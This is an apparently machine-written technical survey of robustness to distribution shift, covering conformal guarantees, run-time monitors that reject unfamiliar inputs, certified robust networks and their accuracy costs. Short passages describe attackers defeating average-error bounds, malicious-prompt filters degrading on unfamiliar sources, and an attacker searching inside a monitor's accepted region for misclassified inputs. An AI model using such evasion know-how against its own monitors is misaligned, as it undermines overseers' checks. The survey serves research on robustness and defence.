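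Effective robustness separates resistance to shift from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses much more. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to the results of 78 standard models to predict accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the original one, and defined

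$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}})$$

If one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on the shifted one, and standard models with the same original score typically fall to 68%, the model has an effective robustness of +7 points. A second model that falls from 90% to 76%, where standard models typically fall to 81%, has an effective robustness of −5. A model with a positive value can still be the worse choice. Networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of similar video frames. But among ResNet-50 models, those with such training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than those without it, because the training had lowered their general accuracy.

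Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that robustness to artificial corruptions rarely carried over to natural shifts, such as photographs collected in a different way. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains on new photographs were about one or two points.

Scores have risen considerably since. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image model trained without labels, reports an error of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, the lowest of the nine models with a result. The model's accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and settings, was 79.0%, up from 66.4% for its predecessor. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by only 1.1 points, to 88.4%, so most of the improvement on ObjectNet looks like effective robustness. However, such scores can overstate robustness. *From Approximation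 to Emergence* warns that a benchmark may resemble the pretraining data, in which case it doesn't test a real shift.

The trend behind effective robustness can also fail. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model specialised for one distribution of problems beat the baseline on similar problems. Its advantage disappeared as the problems became less similar, and it did worse than the baseline on the least similar ones.

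### Guarantees with an allowance for shift

A benchmark score describes shifts that somebody has already collected. Some guarantees extend to new ones, but each needs an extra assumption.

#### A limit on how far the distribution moves

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) limits the size of the shift using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to turn their distribution into the new one. All distributions within a distance $r$ of the old one form a Wasserstein ball.

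Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's loss on input $x$, let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between two inputs, and choose a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance. For each old input, find the nearby input with the highest loss after paying that price:

$$\phi(x)=\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\gamma\,d(x,x')\big]$$

By definition, $\ell(x')$ is at most $\phi(x)+\gamma\,d(x,x')$ for every pair of inputs. Pairing old inputs with new ones in the cheapest way and averaging both sides gives, for every distribution in the ball,

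$$\text{average loss in use}\ \le\ \text{average of }\phi\text{ over old inputs}+\gamma r$$

If the average of $\phi$ is 0.05, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.1, the loss in use is at most 0.10. Sinha and colleagues train the model on worst-case altered copies of its training data to keep this bound low. They prove that this takes little computation, but only for moderate levels of robustness and a smooth loss, which ordinary ReLU networks don't have.

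Choosing $r$ is the larger difficulty. If a new stain changes every colour value in a 96-by-96-pixel Camelyon17 patch by a tenth of the full range, a pathologist would see only a slight tint, but the patch moves by a Euclidean distance of 16.6. The second term of the bound is then 8.3 instead of 0.05, which makes the bound useless.

#### Reweighting the calibration examples

Conformal prediction can allow for covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the correct answer for any given input doesn't change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each calibration example a weight

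$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and chooses the threshold from the weighted scores. Take the earlier case in which 90% coverage was an average of 98% for employees' digits and 82% for students'. If students come to write 90% of the digits instead of half, coverage falls to 83.6%. The weights are $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for a student's digit and $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for an employee's, so each student's score counts nine times as much. This raises the threshold and restores 90% coverage for the new mixture.

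The weights are easy to find here because there are only two groups. Images would require the ratio for every possible input, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that it must be known or accurately estimated. Unlabelled inputs from the new setting are enough for an estimate, but the 2019 paper demonstrated this only on an example with few dimensions. *JAWS* (2022) adds that every kind of input in the new setting must have been possible in the old one. A scanner with a new colour profile violates this condition, because no calibration example can represent its images. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the new distribution must also be fixed in advance, which is not the case if people choose the next inputs based on earlier results.

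A cruder approach is to keep the original threshold and accept lower coverage. If the shift changes the probability of every event by at most five percentage points, 90% coverage can't fall below 85%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) discusses results for such bounded shifts and weights for label shift, in which the proportions of the correct answers change.

A model's settings can shift as well as its inputs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated language models under one setting and used them under another, such as after compression. For one small DeepSeek model with a 90% target, coverage fell from 99.3% with matching settings to 91.1% in the worst mismatch. Coverage stayed above the target only because it was so high when the settings matched.

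#### Adjusting as results come in

If the correct answer becomes known soon after each prediction, the system can correct itself. A method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 updates the permitted error rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next sets larger, and a success makes them slightly smaller. The system returns every answer and can't miss if $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, and it returns none and must miss if $\alpha_t$ rises above 1. So $\alpha_t$ stays close to the range from 0 to 1, which is possible only if the miss rate over time is close to the target. With a 10% target, a step of 0.01 and 10,000 predictions, the miss rate must be between 9.1% and 10.9%,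 whatever the inputs are.

This guarantee requires no assumption about the shift, but it requires prompt feedback. A shop forecasting tomorrow's sales learns the result the next day, while a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the system may miss many times in a row just after conditions change.

#### Local labels

A hospital without prompt feedback can still have experts label a small local sample. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to correct an average. If a model reports tumours in 30% of all local patches but overcounts by six percentage points on the labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 24%. The estimate is right on average however poor the model is, and adapting the model to local data narrows the margin of error. The corrected average doesn't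 show which individual patches the model misread.

### When someone chooses the inputs

A bound on average error can still hold, in weaker form, after a limited shift in the inputs. If no input becomes more than $B$ times as likely as before, and the correct answers stay the same, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of $B$. With $B=1{,}000$, a model that failed once in a million inputs would fail at most once in a thousand.

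An attacker isn't subject to any such limit. As with forbidden prompts, an attacker can raise the failure rate to 100% by repeatedly sending one misread image, so a bound on the average failure rate gives no protection. Online adjustment keeps the average miss rate near its target even against an attacker, but the attacker can try to concentrate the misses on the cases that matter most.

Filters for malicious prompts face this problem constantly because attackers write the inputs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested such filters on data from sources absent from their training. One filter scored 0.997 on held-out examples from familiar sources but 0.912 on examples from unfamiliar sources. A score of 1 means that the filter ranks every malicious prompt above every harmless one. The score dropped even though nobody had designed prompts to defeat this particular filter.

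### Monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check at run time whether its guarantee applies. Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that accepts an input only if it resembles cases the model has already handled correctly. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and record its internal values for each decision.
2. Group similar records into clusters and draw a box around each, defined by a range for every value.
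3. Mark a box as positive if it represents correct decisions and negative if it represents mistakes.
4. For a new input, accept the model's answer if its internal values fall in a positive box, and reject it if they fall in a negative one. An input outside all the boxes is unfamiliar, so the monitor can't vouch for the answer.

Each box can have its own error bound. If a box contains 1,000 labelled examples and the model was right on all of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits its error rate there to 3.9%, with 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence that 100 such boxes all meet their limits, each limit must rise to 6.2%. The examples must be separate from those used to draw the boxes. A second bound covers how reliably the monitor recognises inputs that belong in the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues left the mathematics for combining the two bounds to future work.

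The drawback is that the monitor rejects some inputs. Bensalem and colleagues note that a monitor that rejects every input makes any model safe but useless. At a new hospital with a different stain, most patches might fall outside the boxes, and pathologists would have to read all of those. This is still better than an unnoticed rise in errors to 30%. Larger boxes would accept more patches, but some would be less like the known cases.

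A monitor can't detect every shift. The error bound for a box assumes that new inputs inside it are distributed like the old ones, but a new hospital may send mostly the difficult cases near the box's edge. If the definition of a tumour changes, the images look the same and the monitor still accepts them. An attacker who knows the boxes can also search for an image inside one that the model misclassifies.

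### Testing guarantees at new sites

In a fair trial, developers would state an error bound and the shifts it allows for, then count errors at hospitals not involved in development. They would also have to report the share of rejected inputs and the size of the answer sets.

The trial would need many hospitals, because thousands of patches from one hospital reveal little about the next. If a bound holds at all five hospitals in Camelyon17, it could still fail at up to 45% of similar hospitals, with 95% confidence. Success at 34 hospitals would lower that limit to 8.4%, and success at 59 would lower it to 5%. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a benchmark with data from 34 medical centres, but the benchmark currently measures whether biological features outweigh the traces of each hospital in a model's internal values, not whether error bounds hold.

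For language models, a new group of users is the equivalent of a new hospital. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes 192 pairs of datasets built from real prompts and compares models fine-tuned on one dataset in a pair with models fine-tuned on the other. Researchers could use such pairs to test error bounds as well as average performance.

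Developers could certify a model once and sell it widely if bounds with a built-in allowance for shift held at nearly all new sites, with few rejections. If the bounds held only after each site had labelled its own sample, the guarantee would depend on the site as well as the model, and every new scanner would require another sample.

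## What certified models cost and how large they can be

Even a guarantee that holds under new conditions is of little use if no accurate model can meet it. Networks with worst-case certificates have so far been much less accurate than ordinary ones, and most have been small. Some researchers think robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy, while others blame a shortage of training data or current training methods.

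### Building a certified network

Developers start by choosing a distance measure and a radius, because a network trained for one distance measure may have only tiny certified radii for another. They also need an architecture with a known limit on how much it magnifies changes to its input, a training loss that widens the margins between scores, and a sound certifier.

The architecture usually relies on orthogonal layers. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights $W$. The matrix is orthogonal if

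$$W^\top W=I$$

where $W^\top$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $I$ is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a list but can't stretch or shrink it. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.6,0.8)$, which still has length 1. Two inputs stay equally far apart through any number of such layers. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore exactly 1 and not an overestimate.

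An ordinary training step adds a small correction to $W$, which spoils the orthogonality. Developers can penalise deviations during training, but $W$ is then only approximately orthogonal. They can also calculate $W$ from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, but this slows training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply $W$ by a small rotation at each step:

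$$W_{\text{new}}=W\exp(\Delta),\qquad \Delta^\top=-\Delta$$

The exponential of such a $\Delta$ is always orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of its series, such as $I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2$, approximate it well, and the program removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. Hu and colleagues' network, LipNeXt, also doesn't use the learned sliding filters found in most image networks. They prove that a filter acting on a single channel preserves distances only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign, so LipNeXt instead shifts some of its values by one position.

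A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough, since a network with tiny margins has valid certificates with radii close to zero. One remedy is the hinge loss. If $M$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score, the loss for a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ and a target radius $\varepsilon$ is

$$\max\left(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon-M\right)$$

With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.14$, the required margin is 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the loss, while one with a margin of 0.30 adds nothing. Because $L$ is fixed, the network can't widen its margins by scaling up all its scores, so it has to move its decision boundaries away from the training images.

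Adversarial training aims at the same goal without a certificate. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}\big(N_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so the program uses an attack, often with ten gradient steps. Brau and colleagues explain that the attack may miss the worst perturbation, which means that training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The finished network may be very robust, but nothing in its construction proves it.

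### Certified accuracy on photographs

The table gives LipNeXt's results for Euclidean distance. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images.

| Test images | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra generated images | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
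| CIFAR-10, same network | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for the larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A radius of 0.14 allows one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 of the 255 levels, or all 3,072 values to change by about two-thirds of a level each. Even so, the best CIFAR-10 network classifies 11% of the test images correctly but has no certificate for them at that radius. The gap in accuracy between certified and uncertified models is much larger on ImageNet. DINOv3, an uncertified model, classifies 88.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt, though the two also differ in their training data.

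LipNeXt's lead over BRONet, an earlier certified network with 86 million parameters, depends on whether BRONet was trained with generated images. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 41.2%, without using generated images. BRONet had 37.6% without them and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt therefore leads by 3.6 points on equal data, but by only half a point when BRONet uses the extra images, although BRONet is less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's size.

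#### What verifiers can prove

For the maximum distance, which limits the change to each colour value separately, developers usually train an ordinary ReLU network to be easy to verify, then run a separate verifier on each image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

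Contributors chose the tasks, often removing easy ones, and each task had a time limit, so a score of 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can certify 94% of a typical network's answers. The largest network had 138 million parameters but was used in only 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The verifiers also made mistakes. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed program, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. The organisers eventually want to require a proof that another program can check.

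One contributor's tests are more informative about accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks for certification and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| CIFAR-10 network | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
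| Standard | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wide network might be the more robust of the two at 2 levels, since its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, but the verifier ran out of time on too many images to tell. At 8 levels, a faster verifier would hardly help, because it could raise certified accuracy to 36.8% at most. Nearly all of the shortfall there comes from the trained network.

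### More data and computation

Adversarially trained networks score far higher at the same 8 levels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack. The accuracy under attack is twice the certified figure, but it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Training also took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and hundreds of millions of generated images, so this network differs from the certified one in more than its lack of a certificate.

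To estimate what more resources would bring, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted a scaling law. For perfect generated images, it has the form

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{P^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ remains. The fit implies that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that approaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations. That is roughly a billion times the computation used to train their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. An extrapolation this long can't be precise, but even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high, training would still take three years on those processors. The resulting network would only sort small photographs into ten classes.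 Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

Part of the remaining 10% comes from the metric. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. Excluding those images raises the network's score to 79.5%. The team estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set, assuming they would get right every image the network did. A network that scored 100% would therefore be too invariant, because it would keep the original label even when the attack had changed what the image appears to show.

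Certified accuracy also improves slowly with scale. Brau and colleagues report that it rose by about five points on CIFAR-10 each time the training data doubled. If that trend continued, 20 more points would take 16 times as much data. Larger networks also help if there is enough data. Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. Making the network four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers didn't raise it. In their CIFAR-10 tests without generated images, further increases in size improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, because the network overfitted the small training set.

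### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off comes from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2019). A simple version of their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the correct class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless alone. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise and gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

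An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can reverse the weak ones, so that they look exactly like evidence for the other class. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because 0.06 is too small to change a 1 into a −1. No classifier can have both advantages:

1. After the attack, the strong feature usually favours the correct class, and the weak features favour the wrong one.
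2. Unattacked inputs with the same disagreement also occur, when the strong feature happens to be wrong. For these, the weak features are right.
3. A very accurate classifier must therefore follow the weak features whenever the two disagree, which makes it wrong after the attack.

In this example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The proof is sound but depends on the strong feature being unreliable. If the robust features of real photographs are enough to identify the object, accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

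#### Size as the price

In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke showed that a model with about as many parameters as training examples can't both fit noisy data closely and vary smoothly. For $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, a model with $p$ parameters that achieves such a close fit must have a Lipschitz constant at least on the order of $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

A Lipschitz constant can mislead for classifiers, because halving all the scores halves the constant without changing any answer. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use the average distance $S$ from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. Suppose a classifier's training error is lower, by a fixed amount, than the lowest true error that any classifier in its family can reach. Then, for high-dimensional data that meet a technical condition,

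$$S\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

where the sign means "at most, apart from a constant factor". Keeping $S$ from shrinking as $d$ grows therefore takes about $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that is 154 million. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images of 150,528 values, it is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times LipNeXt's size.

These numbers are probably too high, since realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and $d$ can stand for that smaller number. The result also gives only a minimum size, which doesn't guarantee robustness, and large ordinary networks are still fragile. But it implies that a developer who can build a large enough network need not give up accuracy for robustness, whereas in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, no network size would avoid that tradeoff.

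#### Data as the price

People usually classify photographs accurately and are hard to fool with small changes, so classifiers that are both accurate and robust must exist. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the difficulty is learning them. They prove that for any number of training examples, there is a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn, from that many examples, a robust one that does noticeably better than chance.

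For 50,000 training examples, each input in the construction has 23 values. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last value is tiny, but its sign always gives the class, so an ordinary model can classify every unaltered input correctly from the sign alone. An attacker can set that value to zero, so a robust model has to apply the rule to the first 22. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the model can do no better than chance on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

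Because the rule is arbitrary, this is a worst case, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. In experiments on real images, Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same effect. CIFAR-10 images vary so little along some directions that a robust classifier can't use them, yet an ordinary classifier that sees only those directions is still very accurate. They also found that networks built for certification can fit the training images robustly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain their poorer performance on new images.

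Results from certified networks suggest that much of the present loss in accuracy is avoidable. In 2021, one of the best had a clean accuracy of 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 62.6% at a radius of 0.14. LipNeXt raised both figures by more than eight points without extra data. If the earlier networks had reached a fundamental limit, one figure could have risen only if the other fell. Present methods still involve a trade-off, however. AOL, a 2022 network, has a higher certified accuracy than the same LipNeXt model at a radius of 0.42 (49.0% against 43.3%), but its clean accuracy is 13 points lower.

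### Transformers and text

Most current language models are transformers, whose attention layers don't fit the Lipschitz approach. Attention replaces each token's values with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens' values, so how much a change in the input alters the layer's output depends on the input itself.

Suppose that each token is a single number, the layer uses no other parameters, and there are three tokens: $t$, $c$ and $-c$. The new value of the first token is

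$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+c\,e^{tc}-c\,e^{-tc}}{e^{t^2}+e^{tc}+e^{-tc}}$$

At $t=0$ the weights are equal and the result is 0. The slope there is $(1+2c^2)/3$, which is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$. With $c=100$, moving $t$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the result to 57.5. Since $c$ can be as large as we like, no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. If the inputs have a maximum size, a finite constant exists, but it may be too large to give useful certificates.

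Developers can make attention Lipschitz by replacing its dot products with a measure of distance between tokens, but the known bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images.

Verifiers can bound attention over a small region around one input, so they don't need a global constant. But the transformers in the 2026 competition were tiny. The two in its image-classification benchmark had two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters, and clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. The tasks allowed each colour value to change by only one level.

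Text also needs its own distance measure, such as the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Adding a letter at the start counts as one edit, even though it moves every later letter. One edit can turn a text of 100 lower-case letters into about 5,000 different texts, and two edits can produce more than ten million, so checking each one soon takes a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and others that bounds how much each layer can magnify the distance, so that a single run of the network certifies an answer against a stated number of edits. But one edit can turn "now" into "not", and a certificate that covers this change may guarantee a wrong answer.

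The safeNLP competition benchmark works with the meaning of sentences instead of their spelling. A language model converts a sentence and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers each, and a verifier checks that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box that contains those lists. In one version, the network detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and doesn't show that the language model will place a new rewording inside the box.

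#### Proofs about how a network works

A few researchers have proved results about accuracy itself. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. The correct answer is exactly defined for this task, so a proof can cover correctness as well as stability. If there are 64 possible numbers and each list has four, running the model on all 16.8 million lists proves its accuracy. With 20 numbers per list, there are about $10^{36}$ lists, which is too many to run, so a proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Shorter proofs seemed to require more of this knowledge. A major obstacle was the build-up of small errors with no apparent structure.

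A circuit is a small part of a network that is thought to account for a certain behaviour. Researchers usually test circuits on sample inputs, which leaves the inputs in between unchecked. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead run the full network and a copy of the circuit on the same input, and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs provably stay close for every input in a region. On MNIST, only 19% of the circuits found by sampling passed this check. Their method found circuits that all passed and were only slightly larger, but each took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second, and about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10. They tested only small image networks, and proving that a circuit matches the network doesn't show that either gives correct outputs.

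### Experiments that could decide the matter

A fair comparison would train certified and adversarially trained networks with the same data and computation, then test both on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, without the invalid images. If certified accuracy rose from 35% to near the 74% that adversarial training reaches under attack, most of today's gap would be due to methods and data. If it stayed near 35%, the need for a proof would itself cause a large loss of accuracy. Researchers could also try to certify the adversarially trained network. Success would show that the network is robust and had lacked only a proof, while a stronger attack might show that the 74% was too high.

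Neither outcome would establish a trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues describe. That would require showing that the robust features of real photographs don't contain enough information to classify them. The most direct evidence available comes from testing people on attacked images that are still valid, and Bartoldson and colleagues' small study suggests that people classify most of them correctly.

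For language models, the first step would be a transformer that performs a useful task and is certified robust to several edits on most of its inputs. Its developers would also have to report how many of those edits change the input's meaning, and how much slower or less accurate the model is than an ordinary one.
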